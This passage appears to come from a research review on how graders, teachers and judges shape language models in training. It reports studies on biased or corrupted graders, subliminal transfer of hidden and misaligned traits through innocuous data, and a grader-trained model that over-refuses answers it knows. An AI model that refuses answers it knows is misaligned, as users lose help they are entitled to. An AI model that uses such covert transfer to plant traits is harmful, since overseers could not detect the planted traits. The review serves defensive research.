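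DPO also needed fresh outputs during training. When Kalisz and colleagues spent the whole budget on one batch before training, DPO scored between 0.55 and 0.57 whether the budget was 100 evaluations or 1,000. They conclude that preference tuning a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) requires a large evaluation budget. The advantage is that the tuned model can then keep producing good outputs without further evaluations.

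The ranking of methods is based on one protein. With a second protein and a different score, no method was best at every budget. The study also concerns structure prediction, so a small protein language model already adapted to one protein family may need fewer measurements than Boltz-2 did.

### A search that followed the wrong predictor

All these methods assume the guiding model is roughly right about the outputs it encourages. Minot, Friedensohn and Weber (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design*, report a case in which it probably wasn't. A nanobody is a small antibody fragment with loops that bind another protein and a framework that holds the loops in place. The team wanted nanobodies that bind PD-L1, a protein that helps some tumours evade the immune system, and let the search choose among six frameworks.

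The generator worked on many designs at once. At several points, the method estimated each unfinished design's final shape, and ESMFold2, a structure predictor, scored its fit with PD-L1 from 0 to 1. The method then copied high-scoring designs and dropped low-scoring ones. The expected number of copies was proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ makes score differences matter more. With $\tau=0.1$, a design that scores 0.8 gets on average about seven times as many copies as one that scores 0.6. Scores accumulated from one point to the next. Because the method selected from a single pool of designs from all six frameworks, the high-scoring frameworks gradually came to make up most of the pool.

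One framework received 53% of the search effort, or roughly 1,500 of 2,880 designs. Minot and colleagues then checked the designs with AlphaFold2-Multimer, a structure predictor they had not used for steering. No design on that framework passed. AlphaFold2-Multimer and the predictor used for steering disagreed about how the nanobody would bind to PD-L1.

The search as a whole still produced 10.8 passing designs per GPU hour, compared with 2.2 without steering, because the other frameworks supplied many good ones. A team that looked only at the total would have missed the failure, and judging the designs with ESMFold2 would have made it look like a success.

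AlphaFold2-Multimer might have rejected designs that would bind, so the disagreement doesn't prove that ESMFold2 was wrong. Nobody made the designs in the laboratory to check whether they bind.

Minot and colleagues also tried a more cautious method, which ranks the frameworks by their AlphaFold2-Multimer scores after each round and discards the worse half. This reduces the risk that steering with ESMFold2 makes the search unproductive, and it produced 2.4 to 3.1 times as many passing designs per hour as the unsteered search. But they also used AlphaFold2-Multimer to determine which designs passed, so the measure of these gains is not independent of the method.

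### Keeping the guide and the judge apart

The model that guides a target model should not also judge the result, because even a perfect score can mislead. In *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used property predictors both to reward a small-molecule generator and to evaluate it. On one drug task, reinforcement learning raised the share of molecules predicted to have the requested property from 95% to 100%. But across three drug tasks, the similarity of the generated molecules to real ones fell from 0.96 to 0.64. A predictor fitted to real molecules is less reliable on unfamiliar ones, so the 100% is weak evidence that the generated molecules would work.

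Independence is a matter of degree. A second model of the same family may share the first one's errors, and a model from another family may still apply the same faulty checklist. A specialist's blind judgment is much safer, as are laboratory tests like those Xiong et al. and Ferragu et al. ran on their designs.

An independent predictor is also useful during a search. Minot and colleagues could have checked 30 designs on each framework, 180 in total, before letting any framework dominate. If a framework's true pass rate were 15%, the chance of seeing no passes in 30 would be below 1%, so seeing none would have been a good reason to drop that framework.

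Once a predictor has influenced the search in this way, it can no longer provide the final evaluation of the designs, which should come from laboratory tests. The number of designs to test depends on the expected success rate. If one design in ten works, a team needs to test 29 for a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

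## Biases the target inherits from the auxiliary model

A biased auxiliary model has a consistent tendency that its developers didn't intend, and training doesn't average out this tendency the way it averages out random errors. The bias can come from the experts who labeled the data, from the base model, or from the tuning itself. Developers need to know the source, because replacing the experts won't remove a bias that was already in the base model.

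### Bias from the experts

In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of how people respond to LGBTQ+ news in the American media, raters' political views carried over to language models. Raters judged whether users' writing was hopeful speech, and their disagreements depended more on their political leanings than on their sexual orientation. The researchers then tuned separate models on the labels from Republican, Democratic and independent raters. The models agreed with one another more than the raters did, so tuning reduced some of the differences. But in the study's examples, the Republican raters' trans-exclusionary stance appeared to carry over to the model tuned on their labels.

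These models only classify text, as a grader does, and nobody used them to train a target. The study therefore covers how a rater's opinions affect the classifier, but not how the classifier would affect a target's output.

Physicians may differ less than political partisans, since Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained very little of the variation in labels. But comparing physicians can't reveal a view they all hold. Suppose three physicians from one department always prefer drafts that tell the patient to come in, while most physicians elsewhere would advise waiting a day. The three will agree perfectly, and a grader that learned their preference will score well on their held-out labels.

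The hospital could look for this by having a second department label the same drafts, tuning one grader on each department's labels, and reading the pairs of drafts on which the graders disagree. With only a few hundred labels, two graders will disagree somewhat by chance. To estimate how much, the hospital could tune two more graders, each on a random half of all the labels, and measure how often they disagree.

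### Bias from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading graders, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. An earlier study had scored every token in a grader's vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based grader gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

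To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues used psychologists' lists of agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual achievement, and communion words, such as "friends" and "family", which concern relationships. The prompts were 54 variations on the original question, half of them asking for the worst thing instead of the best. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based graders ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based graders did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

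The difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based graders is moderate. In a search over all single-token answers, the Gemma-based graders' top ten contained an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based graders' top ten contained an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they also favoured communion words, but less strongly.

The same difference appears in the base models' own probabilities, before anyone has turned them into graders. To find the words that best separate two models, Christian and colleagues treated the log-ratio between them as a reward. A plain log-ratio is dominated by junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the tokens' average probability:

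$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities the two models give a token. A junk token that rises from 0.0001% to 0.01% has a log-ratio of 4.6 but a weighted score of only 0.0002, while a word that rises from 20% to 60% has a log-ratio of 1.1 and a weighted score of 0.44. In all 21 comparisons of a Gemma model with a Llama model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in the direction of Llama.

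#### How much data wears it down

Christian and colleagues then trained their own graders from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two graders narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In runs on another dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap closed only at roughly 100,000. A grader built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. One existing pair of graders, built with a technique that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

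A few hundred physician judgements therefore can't be expected to remove such a bias. Starting from a grader already trained on many general preference pairs may help, but the ten leading graders were all of that type and still differed.

The tests used one-word answers, and nobody trained a target model with these graders to see whether its longer answers changed. If the bias carries over to patient messages, a Llama-based grader might favour drafts that stress the patient's own choices, and a Gemma-based grader might favour drafts that mention family support. An accuracy test could easily miss this, since both kinds of draft may be medically sound.

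### Bias from the tuning

Tuning can change a grader's judgement on subjects absent from the tuning data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) tuned two leading open graders on 1,000 preference pairs from either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer labelled as better. In one pair, a two-year-old had just had a first seizure with a fever. The sound answer said a medical professional should see her that day, while the harmful one said there was usually no need to rush to an emergency department.

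The researchers tested the graders on 799 new pairs from eight domains, written by a different AI model from the one that wrote the training pairs. Before tuning, both graders scored the sound advice higher in every pair. The Llama-based grader scored the harmful advice higher in 86.0% of pairs from the seven other domains after medical tuning, and in 97.3% after financial tuning. The rate in individual domains ranged from 55% to 100%.

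The change hardly showed on a standard benchmark, RewardBench 2, where the grader's overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical tuning and to 79.0 after financial tuning. Both scores are still higher than the other grader's 77.9 before any tuning, so a team that downloaded the damaged grader and checked only its overall score would think it was good. No hospital would deliberately label harmful advice as better, but a processing error that swapped the columns of preferred and rejected answers would have the same effect.

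#### The harmless control

Puri and Prakash also tuned the graders on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labeled "better". This control is closer to what a hospital might do. The Llama-based grader still scored sound advice above harmful advice in most of the 799 test pairs, but the average gap between their scores shrank from 37 points to 3. Its error rate rose from 0% to 9.5%, and to 22% on medical questions. Those figures come from tuning a small set of added weights. Updating all the weights instead raised the error rate to 19.4% overall and 40% on medical questions.

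The average lead shrank about twelvefold, but the standard deviation shrank only sixfold, from 13.3 to 2.3. If every lead had shrunk by the same factor, sound advice would still have won every pair. If the leads were normally distributed with the new mean and standard deviation, 9.4% of them would be below zero, which is almost exactly the observed error rate.

The grader's geometry explains where the lead went. A scalar grader computes its score from its internal state $h$ at the last token and a fixed list of weights $w$:

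$$r=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between them. Tuning hardly changed the two lengths, so the angle determines the score. The table gives the average angles for the Llama-based grader and the share of all 799 pairs in which it scored the harmful advice higher.

| Grader | Angle, sound advice | Angle, harmful advice | Average lead of sound advice | Harmful advice scored higher |
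|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 77.9° | 92.8° | 37.1 | 0% |
| After politeness tuning | 89.9° | 91.1° | 3.0 | 9.5% |
| After harmful medical tuning | 90.0° | 89.0° | −2.6 | 87.6% |

Both kinds of tuning reduced a 15-degree difference to about one degree. A further turn of about two degrees was then enough to reverse the order, and only the harmful data caused that turn. Most of the reduction had already happened by step 10 of 63, when the grader still favoured sound advice.

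Part of the control's error rate may come from its data. The politer answers tended to be less specific, and Puri and Prakash point out that their harmful answers were also the more reassuring ones. Physicians who label drafts mainly for bedside manner could create the same problem. But the control made few errors on broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On 800 pairs of answers to these questions, it scored the harmful answer higher only 0.1% of the time, compared with 17% after harmful medical tuning and 37% after harmful financial tuning.

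#### What this means for a target

Puri and Prakash didn't train a target using these graders, so harm to a target is a plausible inference. The experiments cover only two graders from one developer, mostly with a single run per setting.

They did tune ordinary language models directly on the same harmful pairs. After DPO, a Llama model gave the harmful answer the higher probability in about 70% of test pairs, up from 25%, a smaller rise than for the grader built on the same model. Yet none of the 800 answers that model wrote to the broad questions was misaligned. A model can evidently rank a harmful answer above a sound one and still not write it. For the hospital, this modestly favours training the target directly, because a target trained with a grader learns only from the grader's rankings.

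### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing every biased example from the training data can fail to keep a bias out of the target, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept 10,000 correctly formatted completions, which contained only digits, spaces and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. They call this subliminal learning.

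Harmful traits also passed from teacher to target. Cloud and colleagues took a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after tuning on insecure code and had it solve school mathematics problems. They removed every wrong answer and every solution that looked even slightly suspect, then trained a target on the rest. About 8% of that target's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for targets trained on text from harmless teachers.

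Traits mostly transferred only when the teacher and the target started from the same weights. They transferred reliably between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, but not between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 nano.

#### Why a shared origin matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that one small training step moves an imitating target towards its teacher on any data, provided both started from the same weights. A simple case shows the idea. Suppose tuning moves the teacher's weights by a small step $\Delta_T$. On some input, this changes the teacher's output by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the target now takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs, its weights move by $\Delta=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, and

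$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The target never moves against the direction of the teacher's tuning, and almost always moves partly along it, even if the input is a list of numbers and the tuning was about owls. If the target had started from other weights, its sensitivities would be different and it could move against that direction. The proof covers a single step, so it doesn't establish how much of a trait survives full training.

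*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal state in a fairly constant direction, called a steering vector. Fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher then writes shifts the target's internal state in a similar direction. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost completely stopped the trait from passing to the target. Different models represent the same concept by different directions, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them.

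This also helps to predict which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, if a steering vector could make the untrained model favour an animal, the preference for that animal usually passed through numbers too. For the four animals where steering had no effect, the preference didn't pass at all.

#### How reliable is the effect?

Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a teacher's bias from seemingly unrelated data, has been reproduced in open-weight models, but its strength varies with the model and the bias. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that a Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a matched control. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and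 Qwen became less likely to name some animals after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones (0.53, where chance is 0.5), so inspecting the data wouldn't have helped detect the bias.

A model that shows no effect may not be safe. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, transferred the trait to such models by changing the training method. They also cite work in which traits transferred between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. A hospital's messages cover a broader range than number sequences do, so using an auxiliary model with a different origin from the target lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

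Starting the specialists and the target from the same checkpoint makes the specialists easier to combine into one model, but it also opens the hidden channel. A small auxiliary model and a large target usually have different starting weights, even within one family, but the graders that Ye and Benton tuned began as copies of the target.

### Traits in labels and scores

Grades and labels give the target much less information than a teacher's text does, but they can still pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), numerical labels for an unrelated task passed part of the labeller's visual preference to a target with the same origin as the labeller.

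In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) trained a target using only choices between pairs. The target, initially neutral, wrote five number sequences per prompt. A judge built on the same model computed how much more probable each sequence became when the judge was instructed to love a particular animal, such as cats. The sequences with the largest and smallest increases formed a preference pair. Training on these pairs raised the target's preference for the animal, and reversing the labels lowered it. The effect was weakest for pandas. The judge's score is in effect a log-ratio reward that uses an instruction instead of tuning, so the experiment also shows that such a reward can carry an unwanted trait.

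In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the target received only scores from the judge. Targets with 1 to 2 billion parameters wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge that favoured one animal scored this text during training with GRPO. Kim and Choi compared each target with another trained under a judge that favoured a different animal. In 17 of 46 settings, the target's preference clearly moved towards its own judge's animal. The score was the probability the judge gave the text, so an ordinary grader that returns marks for quality might behave differently.

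The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal that the target actually named changed in only two settings. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model, even one from the target's own family. Some targets shifted towards the preferences of judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, but their implied choices changed by at most one percentage point.

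### What each way of guiding passes on

No experiment has compared how much bias the five ways of guiding pass on, but the exact solution of the training objective gives a rough estimate. Suppose two replies are equally good and the target writes each half the time, but the auxiliary model's bias makes it favour the first 60% of the time. The table shows how often an ideally trained target would write the first reply.

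| Way of guiding | Bias already in the base model | Bias added by the experts or the tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller whose answers the target imitates | 60% | 60% |
| Labeller whose preferences train the target with DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 98% | 98% |
| Grader, $\beta=0.1$ | 98% | 98% |
| Reference policy, with equal rewards | 60% | 60% |
| Token-by-token teacher | 60% | 60% |
| Log-ratio reward, $s=1$ | 50% | 60% |
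| Log-ratio reward, $s=10$ | 50% | 98% |

In the Bradley-Terry formula, preferring a reply 60% of the time corresponds to a score difference of 0.405. Dividing by $\beta=0.1$ gives 4.05, and $e^{4.05}$ is about 57, so the first reply becomes 57 times as probable as the second, which gives the 98%. Training with a grader or preference pairs can therefore turn a slight bias into a near-certainty, and a weaker KL penalty increases this effect.

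Only the log-ratio reward removes the base model's bias, because the subtraction cancels it. This reward would not make a model safe to use if the tuning itself had damaged it, as happened with the graders that Puri and Prakash tuned.

The calculation assumes that the replies are equally good. If the second reply deserved a score one point higher, a bias of 0.405 wouldn't reverse the ranking. The bias would matter again after tuning that shrinks a 37-point lead to 3 points, because small biases can then outweigh large differences in safety.

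The transfer of hidden traits probably depends more on how much information the auxiliary model passes to the target. A teacher's text changed how often the target chose owls by almost 50 percentage points, whereas a judge's scores barely changed any choice. The models and training differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. But if the target and the auxiliary model share an origin, a token-by-token teacher seems the riskiest choice because it supplies a full set of probabilities at every token.

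### Checking the auxiliary model

Most of the useful checks take place before the target's training begins and need little expert time.

Tuning the grader a second time from a different base model takes only computing time. This method revealed the bias towards "Freedom" or "Love". Physicians would need to read only the pairs on which the two graders disagree. The comparison can miss a bias that both base models share. For example, Qwen has an even stronger communion bias than Gemma, so comparing graders based on the two models could make both look neutral.

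The hospital should also test the grader outside its domain. An AI model can write pairs of answers about money, home repairs or the law, one sound and one plainly harmful, and a layperson can check them. If the true error rate is 9.5%, as it was after politeness tuning, 30 pairs have a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. The hospital should record the gap between the two scores as well as which answer scored higher, because the gap shrinks sharply before the errors appear.

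To help interpret the result, the hospital could tune a copy of the grader as a harmless control, using the same number of pairs and the same settings but labels that reflect something trivial. If the lead collapses in both graders, the tuning procedure is at fault. A lower learning rate or fewer steps might then help, although Puri and Prakash didn't test either. If only the real grader starts to favour harmful advice, the labels are the likely cause.

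For a specific worry, such as harshness, Kim and Choi offer a more technical check. The same judge scores a sample of the target's outputs twice, once with an instruction to value harshness and once with an instruction to value gentleness. The developers then calculate whether the outputs that score higher under the first instruction are also the ones that become more probable when the target moves towards harshness. In 12 tests with such traits, the three where this link was weakest showed no transfer, and in the other nine the target began to move in the predicted direction. Two of those nine later reversed, so the check can warn of a shift but can't predict the final result.

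### Protecting and checking the target

The simplest way to protect the target from hidden traits is to use an auxiliary model with a different origin. This doesn't help against biases that are visible in the scores or labels. It also rules out merging the two models and makes token-by-token teaching harder.

If the target and the auxiliary model must share an origin, a penalty early in training can reduce the bias the target inherits. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned targets on a biased teacher's text while penalising their KL divergence from the original model. The penalty had full weight during the first of three passes over the data, then fell steadily to zero. When the training text was solutions to school mathematics problems, the penalty cut the average rise in the probability of the teacher's preferred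 animal from 3.3 points to 0.9. It barely changed the gain in mathematics, which was 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it.

The results varied between models. Gemma still picked up 4.1 points of the trait, down from 13.3, and Llama lost about 7 points of its gain in mathematics. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a penalty applied late in training worked less well. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some of the target's layers were also less consistent. Kim and Choi used a KL penalty throughout reinforcement learning and the traits still passed to the target, so the penalty isn't a complete defence there either. It also does nothing about biases the target had from the start.

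#### Reading the trait out of the data

Hu and colleagues search a teacher's data for a hidden trait before training on it. They look for the instruction that would make the untouched model most likely to produce that data. They first find a string of numbers that works in place of a written instruction, then have the model put it into words and keep the sentences that best predict the data. On number sequences from teachers that favoured one of four animals, the recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard prompt-search methods never did.

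The method also recovered traits such as sycophancy from real preference data that the researchers had filtered to carry them. Its theory assumes the teacher got its trait from an instruction, so it may work less well for a bias that came from physicians' labels. The hospital could test this by tuning an auxiliary model to have a known, harmless quirk and checking whether the method finds it.

#### Before and after training

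The last check compares the target before and after training. The weighted log-ratio that Christian and colleagues used can list the words whose probabilities changed most. They tested it by tuning a Gemma model to favour ten words connected with authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and all ten appeared at the top of the list. The hospital could ask both versions of its target what matters most in choosing a treatment, and see which one-word answers became more probable.

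This comparison also needs a control, because training changes a target in many ways unrelated to bias. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the change common to both targets varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the change due to the judge's trait. The hospital should therefore train another copy of the target in the same way, using the auxiliary model as it was before tuning, and compare the two copies. It should also test checkpoints from the middle of training. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a trait can rise sharply and then fade, so a target that seems unbiased at the end of training may have been biased at the checkpoint the hospital keeps.

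## When the target or the domain moves away from the auxiliary model

Developers tune an auxiliary model on particular outputs, questions and domain knowledge. Drift is a growing mismatch between that material and what the model has to judge, and the remedy depends on what changed. The target may start to produce outputs or receive questions that weren't in the auxiliary model's tuning data, as when a hospital opens a children's clinic. While learning the domain, the target may also lose general abilities, which the auxiliary model doesn't measure. Or the domain may change, as when a medical society revises a guideline and the auxiliary model keeps rewarding the old answer.

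### Unfamiliar outputs and questions

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a grader's accuracy can be misleading unless developers measure it on the training prompts and the target's current outputs. In experiments for *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), graders that scored higher on RewardBench 2 tended to produce worse targets.

Training doesn't always lead to over-optimisation, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter target through 100 training steps and compared all 25,600 of its outputs with an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the target's true accuracy throughout. That is encouraging, but 100 steps on questions with definite answers is a fairly easy test.

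In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a larger vision model on labels from a small image classifier, as Burns and colleagues had done. The classifier had been trained on ordinary photographs. When the images it labelled were also ordinary photographs, the larger model recovered about 61% of the gap. When the images were corrupted, and so unfamiliar to the classifier, the larger model did worse than the classifier for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

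The same thing happened with medical images. The small classifier was right on 66.9% of tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital. The larger model reached only 67.8% accuracy with the classifier's labels, but 97.9% with true labels.

#### Weighting several supervisors

Jeon and colleagues' remedy is to train several weak supervisors from different random starting points and mix their labels:

$$\sum_i \theta_i f_i(x),\qquad \sum_i \theta_i=1$$

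Here $f_i(x)$ is supervisor $i$'s prediction and $\theta_i$ is its weight. Training adjusts the weights along with the target. If three supervisors predict tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, equal weights give a label of 0.6, while weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 give about 0.78.

Early in training, the target is still poor, and the weights could shift to whichever supervisor agrees with it. To prevent this, the target first trains with equal weights on examples where all the supervisors agree. By the end of training, the most accurate supervisor usually had the largest weight, although the method set the weights without true labels. The table shows the share of the gap recovered on unfamiliar data.

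| Task | One supervisor | Three, equal weights | Three, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, average of three datasets | 1.8% | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| US medical exam questions, 7B target | 17.9% | −2.6% | 42.6% |
| US medical exam questions, 70B target | 17.5% | 3.6% | 19.0% |
| Harmless answers, with supervisors trained on helpfulness | 21.8% | 40.6% | 58.9% |

The medical figures are much weaker than they look. For the 7-billion-parameter target, recovering 42.6% of the gap meant an improvement of only 0.8 points. The supervisors were trained on Indian exam questions and scored 25.7% on the American ones, about what guessing among four options would give, so no weighting of them could help much.

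In the main experiments, the supervisors differed only in their random seeds, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures how human experts differ. But the supervisors' accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, which suggests that disagreement between them could be an easy warning sign to check. The hospital could tune three copies of its grader with different seeds and look for types of message on which they disagree unusually often.

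#### A doubt that spreads to new questions

Several graders can also agree and be wrong. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". At a strict setting, one grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave about the capitals of former states, in a training set of 750 questions. On new questions, the trained target then refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it hadn't forgotten them.

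The overall figures did not reveal the problem, because targets trained with strict graders refused about as many known answers as targets trained with random rejections that made them abstain equally often (25.5 versus 26.6 per 100 new questions). A majority vote of five graders didn't help, because the graders were uncertain about the same answers. Testing the grader on the capitals of former states would have underestimated the problem, since the Llama targets refused to give most of the capitals that their own graders would have accepted.

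A hospital's grader that penalizes advice about rare diseases slightly too heavily could train the target to avoid the subject altogether. Physicians would have to check the target's replies by topic to notice this.

### General abilities the target loses

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured what seven models lost when tuned on legal or medical data mixed with general data. After legal tuning, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model seemed unharmed on tests of knowledge (up 0.4%) and instruction following (up 0.7%), but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. All these changes are relative to the model's starting score.

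Under matched conditions, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.7%, compared with 2.7% for DPO. Legal fine-tuning also made Gemma models less likely to attempt requests that left out information, a relative drop of 54.9%. That would matter to a hospital because patients' messages are often incomplete.

Other studies found smaller losses. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary medical fine-tuning lowered an average score on general tests from 86.1 to 81.3. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low to moderate forgetting after further pretraining on a domain, with less in larger models. Thede and colleagues, however, found no consistent effect of size. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) found no catastrophic forgetting in German clinical models, and several improved slightly. But its general tests of knowledge,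 reasoning and mathematics may have missed some losses, since the legal Qwen model had also looked fine on a general knowledge test.

There is no dependable fix for the forgetting that domain tuning can cause. Thede and colleagues found that replacing domain data with general data didn't reliably reduce it. Averaging the tuned model with the original did, and so did training only a small set of added weights, but both methods lost some of the improvement in the domain. Applying DPO after fine-tuning recovered some lost abilities. A frozen copy of the target model can also serve as an anchor during distillation.

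*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* gives less weight to training tokens that contradict a confident prediction. It kept the general average at 84.5 with no loss on medical tests. This weighting could be the wrong choice after a guideline revision, when the model's confident prediction is what has to change.

### Outdated medical and legal knowledge

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about guideline revisions. Each question offered the current answer, the superseded one, two distractors and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the superseded answer 15.1% of the time. The medically tuned MedGemma-4B chose it 25.0% of the time, slightly more often than the general Gemma-3-4B (22.7%), so medical tuning didn't protect against outdated advice.

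Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at each model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because older guidelines appear in more of the training text. A recent cutoff therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's answers will reflect current advice.

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the 2025 European urology guideline dropped its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. A grader tuned on 2024 labels could still favour drafts that recommend the drug.

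In law, an older answer is sometimes correct because a dispute may depend on the statute in force at the time. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) therefore grades answers to German legal questions partly on whether they apply the right version. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, found that models lost 0.79 points when they missed repealed law and 0.25 when they read an amended version. For scale, the best open-weight model scored 4.94 with a search tool. Developers should keep superseded documents and label them with dates.

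None of these studies tuned a grader on old guidance and then used it to train a target after the guidance was revised. The risk that an outdated grader would train the target to give outdated answers is therefore an inference, but a strong one, because training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly.

### Retraining the auxiliary model or supplying current documents

Adding the revised guideline to a generative grader's prompt takes minutes and needs no new labels, but the grader may not apply it properly.

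In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for the new recommendation. Across 1,709 revisions, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change 98.0% of the time but included every clinically important part only 77.9% of the time. For the medically tuned MedGemma-27B, the figures were 94.1% and 60.4%. Of 144 responses that clinicians judged incomplete, 61 were clinically wrong.

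Judging a response seems easier than writing one if the judge has the finished new recommendation. When GPT-5 had it, the model agreed with two clinicians' joint verdict on correctness in 89.7% of 300 responses and on completeness in 85.3%. The clinicians had initially agreed with each other on 86.0% and 88.0%, respectively. These results support having a physician write out what changed and give that to the grader along with the guideline. Letting the model search for itself is less reliable. In Guan and colleagues' tests, search tools changed accuracy on current guidelines by between −3.2 and +5.6 points, and in one failure the model found the right guideline but also retrieved conflicting pages.

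A grader may also disregard the document. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers and told judges to grade by the replacements. On questions about changing facts, random replacements lowered GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 97.1% to 64.3%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.1%. Plausible replacements, which are more like a guideline revision, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.0% to 89.6% and barely affected GPT-5's.

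#### An incomplete list of current documents

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) ran the closest test of a judge facing changed documents. They wrote answers that cited 48 replaced internet standards and gave general judges the titles, dates and summaries of each old standard and its replacement. When the judges also had access to a correct record of replacements, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

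| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | Same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

An incomplete list was worse than no list. The warning mostly fixed this for the three larger commercial models, but it brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 older standards that a newer standard had updated but not replaced, up from none without the warning. A hospital that gives its grader a list of current guidelines should include the warning and, above all, keep the list complete.

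#### When to retrain

Retraining takes longer, and the hospital has to test the grader again. But retraining can teach the grader how physicians apply a new rule, which the guideline may not explain. It's also safer for a scalar grader that has never seen documents in its prompts, because such a grader hasn't learned to use them.

Physicians may have little work to do if the hospital has stored each label with its topic and date. If a revision affects 1% of 3,000 labels, they have to judge 30 again, which takes about three hours. Leaving the old labels in would train the grader on contradictory examples.

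For most revisions, the hospital should add the document to the auxiliary model's prompt immediately and retrain that model at the next planned refresh. Neither step changes a target model that has already finished training, so the target also needs the document in its own prompt.

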